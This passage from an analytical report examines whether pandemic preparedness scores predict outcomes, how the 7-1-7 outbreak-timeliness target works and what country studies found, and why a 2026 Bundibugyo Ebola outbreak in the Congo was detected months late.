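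Geography could also outweigh the effect of preparedness. The New Zealand public health group PHCC reports that higher GHS Index scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality outside islands but had no meaningful relationship with it on islands, which can close their borders even without good laboratories.

### Whether a preparedness score has to predict anything

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the handling of COVID-19, thought the scores' failure to predict outcomes called for "a fundamental reassessment" of how to measure preparedness. Stoto, Nelson and Kraemer (2023), in *Does it matter that standard preparedness indices did not predict COVID-19 outcomes?*, disagree. They object to the data, for the reasons above, and to judging a country by its cumulative cases or deaths as of one date. A government might do well before vaccines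 arrived and badly afterwards, or protect some groups and not others, and a single total would not show this.

They mainly argue that SPAR exists to hold states to their IHR obligations, and that the JEE exists to find gaps that a government and its donors can fill. Political leadership and public trust also affect how an epidemic goes, but states cannot hold each other accountable for having good leaders. On this view, capacities are "necessary but not sufficient", and a score can be useful for finding missing capacities even if it doesn't predict deaths.

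Stoto and colleagues are right about accountability. If a state has promised to build a laboratory network, it makes sense to check whether the network exists, whatever happened in 2020. The evidence also supports them on governance. In the 2023 study, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the mortality ratio, compared with −0.25 for the detection category and −0.12 for the indicator on real-time surveillance. Risk environment was the only category whose association survived when Ledesma and colleagues used the WHO and Economist estimates. (Stoto and colleagues describe this category's effect as controlling for the other five, but the 2023 study tested each category separately.)

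The argument is weaker as a defence of using scores to find gaps. If a capacity is necessary for a good result, countries without it should do badly, while countries with it may do well or badly depending on their leaders. Scores and outcomes would then still be loosely correlated, so finding no correlation in good data would count against the claim that the capacities are necessary. By July 2020, Sri Lanka had less than one reported death per million despite ranking 120th on the GHS Index. One country early in a pandemic proves little, but it is some evidence against the view that every item on the list is necessary.

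Donors and finance ministries also need some reason to believe that filling a gap will save lives, and a score that is never checked against results can't give them one. The purpose of a score should affect how we test it, but we still need to test it. One reasonable test would compare each capacity with the result it should affect most directly, such as laboratory capacity with the share of infections found.

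### Detecting an epidemic and controlling one

Most of these studies measure how well countries controlled the epidemic, not how quickly they detected it. Deaths depend on how far the virus spread, how old and healthy people were, what the government did, and when vaccines arrived. A country could find its first case within a day and then let the virus spread, or find it late and still contain it. Jang and colleagues found that countries with higher scores for early detection had fewer excess deaths in 2021, which is encouraging, but by then every government had known about the virus for at least a year.

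Haider and colleagues measured detection speed by counting the days from 31 December 2019, when WHO's China office learned of the outbreak in Wuhan, to each country's first confirmed case, stopping on 20 February 2020. By then 26 countries had reported a case. The risk of importing the virus, estimated from air travel out of four Chinese cities, explained 63% of the variation in timing once they excluded Nepal as an outlier. The GHS Index added little to this explanation. Higher JEE scores had a small but statistically significant association with faster detection. If the coefficient is in days, as it appears to be, a country scoring 20 points higher out of 100 found its first case one day earlier.

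This is weak evidence that the scores are irrelevant to detection. A late first reported case may mean that the virus arrived late or that nobody noticed it arrive, and travel data can only partly distinguish between these explanations. The regression also left out countries that had found no case by 20 February, which may include the countries that were worst at detecting the virus. Iran reported 43 cases on 24 February, but one model estimated that the true number on that date was about 18,300. Iran appears to have exported cases to at least 12 countries by the end of that month.

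The share of infections that a country found is probably a better measure of its surveillance. In the 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues, a 10% higher GHS Index score was associated with a 15% higher share of infections reported. Countries with fairly strong laboratories reported about twice as large a share as countries with none, but the indicator for real-time surveillance and reporting made no difference. The index also had no association with the number of tests, so even this result depends on modelled estimates of infections.

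Counting infections with a known virus is a different task from noticing an unknown one. Almost every government knew by January 2020 to look for pneumonia in travellers from Wuhan, and a ministry that would have taken months to recognise a new disease alone could find its first case within days of a warning. Only China had to recognise COVID-19 without a warning from abroad, and Haider and colleagues excluded China from their analysis of detection times.

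## How quickly outbreaks are noticed

Self-assessments and expert visits mainly record what a country has in place. A more direct way to judge its surveillance is to count how many days it took to notice past outbreaks.

In 2021 Resolve to Save Lives, a health organisation in New York, proposed the 7-1-7 target: detect an outbreak within 7 days, notify within 1 day, and complete the early response within 7 more. WHO built the target into its 2023 guidance on reviewing outbreaks, and the Pandemic Fund now counts how many countries use it. Resolve to Save Lives hosts the 7-1-7 Alliance, which gives countries money and technical help to apply the target. According to the Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026), half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving towards it.

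### When each interval starts and ends

The standard definitions come from *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023), the first study to apply the target in several countries.

| Interval | Starts | Ends | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The outbreak emerges | Someone first records it, in any system | 7 days |
| Notification | Detection | A health authority responsible for acting first receives a report | 1 day |
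| Early response | Notification | Officials have completed all the applicable early actions | 7 days |

The definition of the date of emergence depends on the type of event. For a disease not normally present in the country, it is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. For an endemic disease such as dengue, it is the day cases rose above their usual level by a preset amount. For other events, such as a chemical poisoning, it is the day the event first met the country's criteria for reporting.

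The seven early actions are sending investigators, analysing the spread and risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, starting treatment and infection control, starting countermeasures such as vaccination, informing the public, and setting up coordination.

Notification here means telling the responsible authority within the country, so a country can meet the one-day target without contacting WHO. The separate 24-hour limit for notifying WHO starts only after national officials have assessed the event.

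### Uganda in 2022

In 2022 Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, a close relative of the virus behind the West African Ebola epidemic. Lamorde (2023), in *Introduction to 7-1-7*, a slide presentation by the alliance's director, gives 5 August as the date of emergence, 17 September for both detection and notification, and 26 September for the end of the early response. The intervals are therefore:

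- Detection: 5 August to 17 September = 43 days
- Notification: the same day = 0 days
- Early response: 17 to 26 September = 9 days

The slide gives 46 days for detection, which would put the start on 2 August, so either the date or the total is wrong. Uganda missed the detection target by more than five weeks on either figure.

About four-fifths of the 52 days had passed before anyone recorded the outbreak. Lamorde attributes the delay to community surveillance that was worn out after COVID-19 and missed an unusual cluster of deaths, and to private clinic staff who did not know which symptoms suggested a viral haemorrhagic fever. The regional hospital in Mubende, which routinely watched for unexplained fevers, suspected one and immediately called the district's response team. The response then took two days longer than its target, partly because money for tracing contacts arrived late.

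### Results from 148 outbreaks

The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025), the largest multi-country analysis before 2026, covers 148 outbreaks in 18 countries in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Americas. Of these outbreaks, 62% met the detection target, 75% the notification target and 47% the response target. About 28% met all three. If the three results were independent, about 22% would have done so (0.62 × 0.75 × 0.47), so outbreaks that were slow at one stage were only slightly more likely to be slow at others.

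Bochner and colleagues had found similar rates for 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022: 54% for detection, 71% for notification, 49% for response and 27% for all three.

These pass rates don't show how late the failures were. In Bochner and colleagues' study, the median time to detection was 6 days, but the slowest detection took 157. Outbreaks noticed on day 8 and day 157 both miss the target, but their consequences can be very different. If cases double every week, an outbreak is a little over twice its original size by day 8 and about 70 times that size by day 43, when Uganda noticed its outbreak.

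In the 18-country analysis, viral haemorrhagic fever and respiratory outbreaks met all three targets most often, at 42% and 38%, compared with 21% for cholera and 18% each for vaccine-preventable diseases and diseases spread by insects. The alliance attributes the difference to the attention and money that the first two groups have received. That seems plausible, although a patient with a haemorrhagic fever is also harder to overlook than another case of measles.

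### Why detection is late

Officials in the 18 countries named 505 causes of delay, which the alliance calls bottlenecks. The most common was a lack of resources for the early response, which affected 30% of outbreaks. Low awareness or clinical suspicion came next, at 28%, and was the leading cause of late detection. Slow laboratory confirmation during the response affected 27%.

Low clinical suspicion, when a health worker sees the patient but does not consider the right disease, can happen even in well-equipped places. Thailand detected only 16 of 29 hotel events within a week, mostly because of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia that people catch from contaminated water. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors tend to test for common infections first and consider Legionnaires'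 only when those tests come back negative. Tourists may have gone home before doctors consider the disease.

Outbreaks are sometimes noticed late because patients delay seeking care or never seek it. In Thailand, officials blamed late detection on patients' delay in seeking care for 227 events and on low suspicion among health workers for 68. In Cambodia, these causes were mentioned 24 and 19 times, and the second mostly concerned private clinics. Villagers there also failed to report sick or dead poultry, an early sign of bird flu, and some feared that officials would cull their birds. Better laboratories won't help much with these problems, because there is no sample to test until someone asks for help.

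The lists of bottlenecks are weaker evidence of what causes delays than they seem. In Liberia, 331 of the 542 bottlenecks officials recorded were at stages that still met their target. In *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics*, Jetoh, Yeabah and colleagues (2026) found that low community knowledge was the only type of bottleneck significantly more common when a target was missed. It made up 22% of detection bottlenecks in late cases and 9% in timely ones. Officials may routinely mention problems such as poor training or a weak phone signal, whether or not these contributed to a delay.

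Bochner and colleagues also compared the helpful and harmful factors in their 41 events with the indicators in the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). Of 291 factors, 248 matched an indicator, so the JEE covers most of what officials thought mattered. Of the factors the researchers could score, 81% corresponded to level 4 or 5, but most evaluated countries score below 4 on most indicators. Another 40 factors matched no indicator, including mobile network coverage, armed conflict and whether people trust the health service.

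### Five countries, but mostly Thailand

By August 2026 researchers had published five country studies covering 1,680 outbreaks. Thailand accounted for 1,435 of these, or 85%. The alliance's summary gives 1,415 for Thailand, but its total adds up only with the higher figure. The percentages below are shares of the outbreaks with usable dates.

| Country | Outbreaks | Detection | Notification | Response | All three |
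|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 1,435 | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |
| Liberia | 134 | 71% | 98% | 59% | 43% |
| Cambodia | 58 | 62% | 88% | 86% | 48% |
| South Sudan | 18 | 50% | 91% | 56% | 44% |

The fifth country is Zambia, with 35 outbreaks. The alliance's summary does not give its detection rate, but reports that 60% of cholera outbreaks met all three targets, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards. *Strengthening Zambia's Response Using the 7-1-7 Framework*, by Nonde, Sinyange and colleagues, separately evaluated ten Zambian events in 2024 and found that the country detected eight on time but completed the early response on time for only two.

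Pooling the outbreaks from the four countries in the table gives a detection rate of about 83%, close to Thailand's own rate. The plain average of the four national rates is 67%. Neither figure represents the world as a whole. Most of the 1,680 outbreaks were in Thailand, a middle-income country with decades of investment in surveillance, so they are weak evidence about poor countries.

The Thai events were also of a different type. Two-thirds were single cases, and some were suspected cases of dangerous diseases that tests later ruled out. Recording one sick patient promptly is useful, but easier than recognising that illnesses in several villages are part of the same outbreak. Mpox, which causes a visible rash and which health workers already knew to look for, made up 61% of Liberia's outbreaks. It does not explain the country's detection rate, which was nearly as high for the other outbreaks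 (69%).

Missing dates make detection rates more uncertain in some countries than in others. Thailand had the dates needed to time detection for 91% of its events, so the share it detected on time must lie between 77% and 87%. Cambodia had usable dates for only 58 of its 134 events, so its share could be anywhere from 27%, if all the others were detected late, to 84%, if all were detected on time. Cambodia detected 62% of the 58 dated events on time, including all 12 food poisonings counted by Mom, Seng and colleagues (2026) in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*. Without the food poisonings, the rate falls to 52%.

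The outbreaks missing from the timing data are probably not a random sample. Liberia left out four of its 138 events, mainly because laboratory confirmation was badly delayed. It had run out of the chemicals for mpox tests and had to send yellow fever samples abroad. In South Sudan, Lako, Thon and colleagues (2026), in *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection*, found usable dates for only 9 of the 25 outbreaks before the country adopted the target, and for all 9 outbreaks afterwards. Record-keeping improved, but the earlier gaps leave no reliable baseline for judging whether detection got faster.

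### Outbreaks that never enter the data

An outbreak that nobody detects has no detection date, so it cannot count as a failure. This is the most serious problem with using 7-1-7 to compare countries, and collecting more dates won't solve it.

Suppose a country has 100 outbreaks in a year. It notices 40 of them, 30 within a week, and reports a timely detection rate of 75% (30 out of 40), although it caught only 30% of all its outbreaks within a week. The country then trains its rural nurses, who find another 30 outbreaks, 10 of them within a week. It now catches 40% of all outbreaks within a week, but surveillance bias again distorts the reported rate, which falls to 57% (40 out of 70).

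South Sudan's 50% and Thailand's 85% may therefore understate the difference between the two countries. South Sudan has clinics that don't function and areas with no surveillance at all. It had only 18 outbreaks with usable dates in more than twelve years, and it must have had many more outbreaks than that.

The rule for endemic diseases can hide slow outbreaks in another way. *Strengthening Outbreak Detection in Africa to Achieve the 7-1-7 Global Framework* (2025), a review of surveillance methods, notes that cases that build up gradually may never cross the preset threshold. Until they cross it, the outbreak has not emerged under the 7-1-7 definitions, however many people are ill.

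### How officials choose the dates

Investigators work out afterwards when an outbreak began, usually from clinic records and interviews. A thorough search often finds an earlier first patient, which makes the measured delay longer. If Uganda's investigators had stopped at the first patient the hospital suspected, the country would have come much closer to meeting the target.

Countries also apply the definitions differently. For rabies, Cambodia starts counting when a person comes to hospital with a dog bite. Rabies usually takes weeks or months to cause symptoms, so the median of 56 days for its five rabies events must include a long period when no doctor could have diagnosed the disease. In Thailand, drug-resistant tuberculosis counts as detected when a patient tests positive for ordinary tuberculosis. The test for resistance takes 3 to 12 more weeks, and this delay appears in the data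 as late notification. Some Thai staff told interviewers that they weren't sure what the emergence and detection dates meant.

### Who takes part and who does the research

Countries choose whether to adopt the target, and governments that want to measure their own delays are probably better at surveillance than those that don't. In Bochner and colleagues' study, officials also chose which events to include. They meant to represent their country's main risks, but they needed events with good records, which tend to be the ones that were handled well.

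The alliance that promotes the target has also produced or supported much of this evidence. It carried out the 18-country analysis and supported the five country studies, which the British foundation Wellcome funded. The alliance's director, Lamorde, co-wrote the Liberian study and Bochner and colleagues' paper. This involvement doesn't seem to have made the numbers flattering, since an organisation that wanted to make its partners look good would not publish a 28% success rate. The risk of bias is greater for claims that using the target makes countries faster.

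The alliance concludes from the five studies that countries that study their own response get better at it, but the evidence is weak. Liberia's detection rate went from 75% to 62% to 78% over three half-years, and Jetoh and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement on any measure. Cambodia's response results are more encouraging. It completed its early response on time for half of its events in 2023 and for all of them in the first seven months of 2025, though there were only eight events in 2023. The Cambodian study's yearly detection figures don't add up to its total, so it is unclear whether detection improved.

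Nobody has yet shown that fewer people fall ill in outbreaks that meet the target. Bochner and colleagues proposed testing this in 2023, and Jetoh and colleagues still listed it as future work in 2026. Finding an outbreak early must help in most cases, but the choice of seven days over five or ten is a judgement about what countries can manage.

7-1-7 data seem more useful than capacity scores for a government that wants to fix its own surveillance, because officials can trace a late detection to a particular clinic or misunderstanding. In one Thai camp, for example, officials found that a diarrhoea outbreak was detected late because aid workers were using the wrong channel to contact the local health staff, and promptly changed the procedure. A country's pass rate is much less informative, especially in comparisons with other countries.

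### WHO's goal of detection within 24 hours

In October 2026 WHO (2026) launched a five-year strategy for its pandemic intelligence hub in Berlin. The strategy aims for every country to be able, by 2030, to detect and understand new health threats within 24 hours of their appearance. In the 18-country analysis, 38% of outbreaks missed even a seven-day target. The median time to detection was 6 days in Liberia, in Cambodia and in the five countries Bochner and colleagues studied. Only Thailand had a median of less than a day, and most of its events were single cases.

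If "appearance" means the first patient's first symptoms, the goal is nearly impossible for a new disease. Most people with a fever don't see a doctor on the first day, and a doctor who sees one such patient has no reason to suspect anything unusual. The goal is more realistic if the 24 hours start when a cluster of cases appears at a clinic or in a local news report. It is also less demanding than a promise about every outbreak, because it concerns what countries are able to do.

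allAfrica's *WHO Pandemic Hub Sets Ambitious Goal to Detect New Outbreaks* (2026) describes how the hub plans to get there. Its best-known tool uses AI to scan thousands of public sources each day for signs of an outbreak, and more than 125 countries use it. Other programmes support genetic sequencing, modelling and national surveillance staff. The scanning could shorten the time between a local report and a national response, but it needs somebody to have written about the illness first. It can do little about a patient who stays at home or a nurse who assumes malaria, and these are among the main reasons for late detection in the 7-1-7 studies.

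Understanding a threat within a day would also require laboratories much closer to patients. In South Sudan, samples from a suspected outbreak travel to the capital by road or on United Nations flights. WHO acknowledges that the goal will need sustained investment.

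## Outbreaks that were noticed late

An Ebola outbreak probably began in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo in February 2026, but nobody identified it until mid-May. The cause was Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire species that causes most Ebola outbreaks. By 2 December 2026, laboratories had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). The virus was still spreading in 44 of the 69 health zones it had reached.

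These counts leave out everyone who fell ill without a positive test. In October WHO noted that 264 of the 372 most recently reported deaths happened outside treatment centres, which it saw as a sign that people were still being diagnosed and treated late.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 remains the largest on record, with at least 28,000 cases and more than 11,000 deaths. But it took about eight months to reach 1,000 deaths (ABC News, *WHO says Congo's Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, 2026), while the Congo's outbreak passed 1,900 within three months of its declaration.

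### From the first deaths to the declaration

The February date comes mainly from genetic sequencing. A virus mutates at a roughly steady rate as it spreads, so researchers can compare samples from different patients and estimate when their viruses last shared an ancestor. WHO's regional director for Africa said in August that this method pointed to February. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) describes a separate reconstruction by the CDC, the US public health agency, which found a first human infection in mid- to late February "plausible" and a start in late April hard to reconcile with the size the outbreak had already reached. The exact date is still disputed.

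| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid- to late February | Probable first infection |
| 30 March | A series of deaths begins to frighten residents of Mongbwalu, a mining area in Ituri province |
| Mid-April | Health officials start to worry about Ebola and collect samples |
| 24 April | The first suspected case in the official investigation, a health worker, falls ill |
| 30 April | The laboratory in Bunia, Ituri's capital, tests the first samples, with negative results |
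| 5 May | WHO receives an alert about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu that has killed four health workers in four days |
| 13 May | A rapid response team carries out an in-depth investigation |
| 15 May | The national laboratory in Kinshasa confirms Bundibugyo virus, and the government declares an outbreak |
| 16 May | WHO's Director-General declares an international emergency |

Most of the May dates are from the first official account, by WHO (2026). It describes a "four-week detection gap" between the health worker's first symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are only 19 days apart. The sequencing evidence puts the true delay at between 11 and 13 weeks.

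Early patients were easy to misdiagnose because Ebola begins with fever, tiredness and muscle pain, as do malaria and typhoid, which are much more common in Ituri. According to WHO's regional director, health workers attributed some of the early cases to those two diseases. The same problem, low clinical suspicion, caused many of the late detections in the 7-1-7 studies.

### Why a negative test gave a false all-clear

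The laboratory in Bunia used GeneXpert, a machine that runs a genetic test inside a sealed cartridge. The test relies on primers, short pieces of DNA that attach to a matching stretch of a virus's genetic material so the machine can copy that stretch many times. If enough copies build up, the result is positive. The primers in the Ebola cartridge match the Zaire species. Bundibugyo virus has a different sequence, so the primers don't attach, and the machine copies nothing and gives the same negative result it would give for a patient with malaria.

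A negative result from this test therefore means "no Zaire virus", but a doctor can easily read it as "no Ebola". Repeating the test doesn't help. The Bunia laboratory tested 20 samples from one health zone and all 20 were negative, but none of those tests could have detected a different Ebola virus.

The result was still informative, because Zaire is usually the species responsible. Only one of the Congo's 16 earlier Ebola outbreaks, in 2012, was Bundibugyo. Suppose an official is initially 30% sure that unexplained deaths are Ebola and assumes that the species will be Zaire 15 times out of 16. A test that never misses Zaire and never detects Bundibugyo would change the probabilities as follows. The last two rows repeat the calculation for an official who is initially 90% sure of Ebola, as one might be after four health workers have died in four days.

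| | Zaire | Bundibugyo | Not Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild suspicion, before the test | 28% | 2% | 70% |
| Mild suspicion, after a negative result | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Strong suspicion, before the test | 84% | 6% | 10% |
| Strong suspicion, after a negative result | 0% | 36% | 64% |

A negative result can reasonably reassure officials who have only a mild suspicion, but if their suspicion is strong, it still leaves more than a one-in-three chance of a rare Ebola species, and the samples should go to a better laboratory at once. The percentages are invented, but they suggest that officials in Bunia had a decent excuse for being reassured on 30 April and a much weaker one after 5 May.

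The samples eventually went hundreds of miles to the National Institute of Biomedical Research in Kinshasa, which has genetic tests for a wider range of viruses. Eight of the first 13 samples it received contained Bundibugyo virus.

### What the capacity scores had shown

The Congo gave itself an overall SPAR score of 37% for 2024, compared with 50% for Africa and 64% for the world, according to WHO's *SPAR* (2024). Its scores were almost certainly 52% for laboratories and 60% for surveillance, well below the world averages of 70% and 80%. WHO's page shows 60% for laboratories and 40% for surveillance, but it seems to attach the older form's labels to scores from the current one. It gives the Congo 52% for food safety, which is impossible because food safety has a single indicator that can only score a multiple of 20%. An average of 52% requires five indicators, and only the laboratory capacity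 has five.

A surveillance score of 60% means Level 3, where national authorities apply the guidelines but districts may not. If the page lists the laboratory indicators in the same order as WHO's form, the government also rated itself at Level 2 for transporting samples. Anyone who read these scores could have expected a slow response to an outbreak in a remote province.

Other ratings were more favourable. A World Bank project that supported surveillance in five Central African countries rated them on the scale of the Joint External Evaluation (JEE). The World Bank's *Regional Disease Surveillance Systems Enhancement Project (REDISSE) Phase IV* (2025) gives the Congo these scores out of 5:

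| Capacity | March 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory testing for priority diseases | 3 | 4 |
| Verifying and investigating events | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory quality | 1 | 3 |
| Transporting samples | 1 | 3 |

The project produced these ratings and had an interest in showing that its money had worked. By its own dates, the transport score rose from 1 to 3 between March and July 2024, which is hard to believe in a country as large as Western Europe. The March ratings may be closer to the judgement of outside experts, because a JEE team had visited in October 2023, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation of the main capacities of the International Health Regulations*.

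The GHS Index's *Congo (Democratic Republic)* (2026) notes that that team found the institute in Kinshasa could test for Ebola and for filoviruses, the wider family that includes Bundibugyo. This was correct, since the institute identified the virus in May. The GHS Index also notes that the government's emergency plan for 2024 to 2027 sets goals for testing but does not cover testing for novel pathogens. Of the published assessments, this came closest to the actual problem, though Bundibugyo was hardly novel, since scientists had known about it since 2007.

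A reader could not have learned from any of these ratings that the laboratory nearest the outbreak could detect only one species of Ebola virus. The laboratory indicators are organized by disease, and Ebola counts as one disease, so a province that could test only for the Zaire species would presumably count as able to test for Ebola. An evaluator could have found the gap by asking what happens to a sample after a negative result, and the answer would have been more useful than knowing whether a rating was a 3 or a 4.

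### Possible warnings in March and April

BEACON, a monitoring project based at Boston University, collects reports of unusual illness from local media and health authorities. After the 2026 outbreak of Bundibugyo virus disease, its staff searched their records and found four earlier clusters that had looked like viral haemorrhagic fever, the group of diseases that includes Ebola (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026, *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*).

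| Reported | Place | Patients | Test results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Beni, North Kivu (Congo) | One suspected Ebola case | Never published |
| 10 March | Bulape, Kasaï (Congo) | One death; several others with similar symptoms | Negative for Ebola, according to unofficial reports |
| 30 March | Mpanda, Burundi | 35 ill, 5 of whom died | Negative for Ebola, Marburg and more than 200 other pathogens |
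| 22 April | Kapoeta East, South Sudan | Three suspected cases | Negative for Ebola, Marburg, yellow fever and Rift Valley fever |

Health authorities sent investigators after these reports, and laboratories usually tested for the most likely viruses, but nobody published a cause for any of the four. Bhadelia and colleagues think the region may lack a way to follow up patients who test negative for the common pathogens. Conflict, displacement and the division of the area among several governments probably made follow-up harder. Officials may also have resolved some of the cases without publishing the results.

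The four clusters may be unrelated to the outbreak, as Bhadelia and colleagues acknowledge. Bulape is far from Ituri. The Burundian cluster stopped growing, and 14% of its patients died, compared with 30% to 50% in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks. The case in Beni seems the most suggestive, because North Kivu later became one of the two worst-affected provinces, but one patient without a published result is very weak evidence. In South Sudan, a negative Ebola test would not rule out Bundibugyo if the test detected only the Zaire species.

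We also don't know how unusual it was to have four such clusters in two months. Bhadelia and colleagues give no figure for an ordinary year, but they say that undiagnosed clusters are common in the region and that the Ituri outbreak was exceptional only because cases kept increasing. If four in two months is typical, there would be about 24 a year, which is too many to treat each as an international emergency but few enough for a reference laboratory to test them all for a wider range of viruses.

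None of the four was in Mongbwalu, where the outbreak is thought to have started. The Red Cross, cited by allAfrica, reported that residents there had been afraid since 30 March. It said the likely trigger was the body of a Mongbwalu resident, which was moved from a coffin bought in Bunia to a replacement from Mongbwalu. The Red Cross published this report on 16 May, the day after the declaration, so a Boston project that searches public sources could hardly have found the fear before anyone had written about it.

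### Weighing the explanations

The GeneXpert blind spot can account for only a small part of the delay, though it has received most of the attention. Nobody seems to have tested these patients for Ebola for the first two months or so. The first test, on 30 April, came 61 to 74 days after the probable first infection, and Kinshasa confirmed the virus 15 days later. The wrong test therefore accounts for about a fifth of the total delay, or less if the first samples date from 5 May, as Bhadelia and colleagues report.

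Those 15 days mattered a lot because outbreaks grow. If cases were doubling every two weeks, about half of all infections up to 15 May occurred after the first negative result. By the day of the declaration, there were already 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

Uganda's experience is the best evidence that a suitable test would have saved time. On 11 May, a private Ugandan hospital admitted an elderly man who had fallen ill after travelling from the Congo. Staff took a sample that day, and a laboratory in Kampala confirmed Bundibugyo virus on 15 May, so Uganda identified the virus in four days from a single patient. The comparison is imperfect because Ugandan doctors may have heard about the deaths across the border. Uganda had also had outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus in 2007 and Sudan virus in 2022, so its laboratories had more reason to test for viruses other than Zaire.

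#### A test for one species

The laboratory in Bunia could not have bought a GeneXpert cartridge that detected Bundibugyo. GeneXpert machines work only with cartridges from their manufacturer, Cepheid, which had none for that species. *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026), a briefing from MSF Access, the medicines campaign of Médecins Sans Frontières, explains that companies developed most portable Ebola tests during or after the West African epidemic, which was caused by the Zaire species. Funding for such tests rises during an outbreak and falls once it is over. The Congo's previous Bundibugyo outbreak had 59 cases, so the market for a Bundibugyo test was small.

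The country's laboratories already had an alternative in some RadiOne machines, made by a small South Korean company, which they had for diagnosing mpox. RadiOne also has cartridges that detect several Ebola species, and these became the main portable test once the response began. *Known pathogen, unprepared system* (Nuzzo, 2026) argues that the scientific tools existed but there were no arrangements for using them. That seems right. An inexpensive standing rule might have been enough, requiring that any patient who looks like an Ebola case but tests negative on GeneXpert has a second sample sent to Kinshasa the same day.

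The Congo was only partly responsible for the blind spot. Donors and manufacturers decided which species to design tests for, and the health ministry, which had very little money, used what was available. But the limits of GeneXpert were known, and the ministry could have written a rule for negative results.

#### Laboratories and transport

MSF Access thinks the delay had more causes than any single missing tool. It also points to laboratories with unreliable electricity, too few trained staff, and poor systems for moving samples and returning results. Only three laboratories in Africa have the highest biosafety rating, and none is in the Congo. Scientists in Kinshasa still identified the virus once they had the samples, so the main weakness seems to have been in the provinces and on the way to the capital. In Michigan Public's *Ebola testing has improved in DRC but still isn't nearly enough*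 (2026), Jean-Jacques Muyembe, the head of the Kinshasa institute, said that the first samples went only as far as Bunia. Another specialist interviewed for the piece said that transporting a sample can take days and that some areas are almost inaccessible.

By July the national laboratory authorities and their partners were assessing which provincial laboratories could diagnose haemorrhagic fevers, according to AFENET (2026), an African network that trains field epidemiologists. This information would have been useful before the outbreak.

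#### Conflict

Armed conflict in Ituri limits the movement of surveillance teams and samples. The province had more than 273,000 displaced people, and aid organisations recorded 11 incidents against their staff in the first three months of 2026. The conflict plausibly explains why samples moved slowly and why deaths in outlying villages went unrecorded. It is a weaker explanation for what happened in Bunia, where sick people reached a medical centre and samples reached a laboratory, but the test came back negative.

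It may have indirectly made the outbreak much harder to recognise, though. People who have fled their homes often die far from anyone who knows them, and where many people die of violence, hunger and malaria, a dozen extra deaths are harder to notice.

#### Aid cuts

Many people suspect that recent cuts in health aid contributed. The timing fits, since the World Bank project closed in May 2025, less than a year before the outbreak. The Congo had also relied heavily on American support. The CDC factsheet *Democratic Republic of the Congo* states that the agency mentored 16 laboratories and helped set up testing for haemorrhagic fevers.

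But this evidence shows dependence on aid, not that a particular cut delayed detection. To show that, we would need an example of a courier service, training course or surveillance post in Ituri that lost its funding and would otherwise have caught the outbreak. The cuts also can't explain why the GeneXpert cartridge missed Bundibugyo, because it had never been able to detect it, even when aid was at its peak. American support also didn't end completely, since CDC is a partner in the laboratory assessment that AFENET describes. Aid cuts could well have slowed detection in the first two months, but the evidence for this is mostly circumstantial.

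#### Slow officials

Officials were worried by mid-April, but WHO received its alert only on 5 May, and the in-depth investigation came eight days later. According to the GHS Index, the government's emergency plan includes measures to verify every alert within 24 hours. Three days after the declaration, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, criticised the delay and blamed it mainly on "critically low" suspicion among local health workers.

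The negative results probably explain much of this slowness but do not fully excuse it. A ministry that believes it has ruled out Ebola will feel less urgency, but under the IHR a state can notify WHO of an event without knowing its cause. An illness that kills four health workers in four days is unusual and has a serious impact, which meets two of the four criteria in Annex 2. National officials who had heard about the deaths could have notified WHO while the laboratory was still looking for the virus.

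Low suspicion in clinics seems to explain the largest part of the delay, with conflict making it worse. The Zaire-only test and the lack of a rule for negative results explain most of the last two weeks. Slow officials probably added some days, but their slowness is hard to separate from the reassurance they got from the test.

### Unable or unwilling to report

The West African epidemic began similarly. About three months passed between Guinea's first known patient, in December 2013, and the declaration in March 2014. Guinea had never had a recognised Ebola outbreak, so its doctors had little reason to suspect the disease. The Congo had had sixteen outbreaks and built up considerable expertise, yet it also took about three months. The two intervals are not strictly comparable, because Guinea's starts with a known patient and the Congo's with a date estimated from genetic data. Still, it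 is discouraging that the country with the most experience of Ebola did no better after twelve years of investment in controlling it.

By contrast, doctors in Wuhan noticed the unusual pneumonia later named COVID-19 in late December 2019, within weeks of the first known patients falling ill. The city's health authority announced a cluster of cases on 31 December. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus by the first days of January, but the sequence was not public until a team in Shanghai released it on 11 January. Police reprimanded a doctor who had warned his colleagues, and officials did not confirm person-to-person spread until 20 January.

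| Outbreak | Probable start | Local suspicion | Cause identified | Public announcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Africa | December 2013 | March 2014 | March 2014 | March 2014 |
| Wuhan | November or December 2019 | Late December 2019 | Early January 2020 | Cluster on 31 December; sequence on 11 January; spread between people on 20 January |
| Congo | February 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 15 May 2026 |

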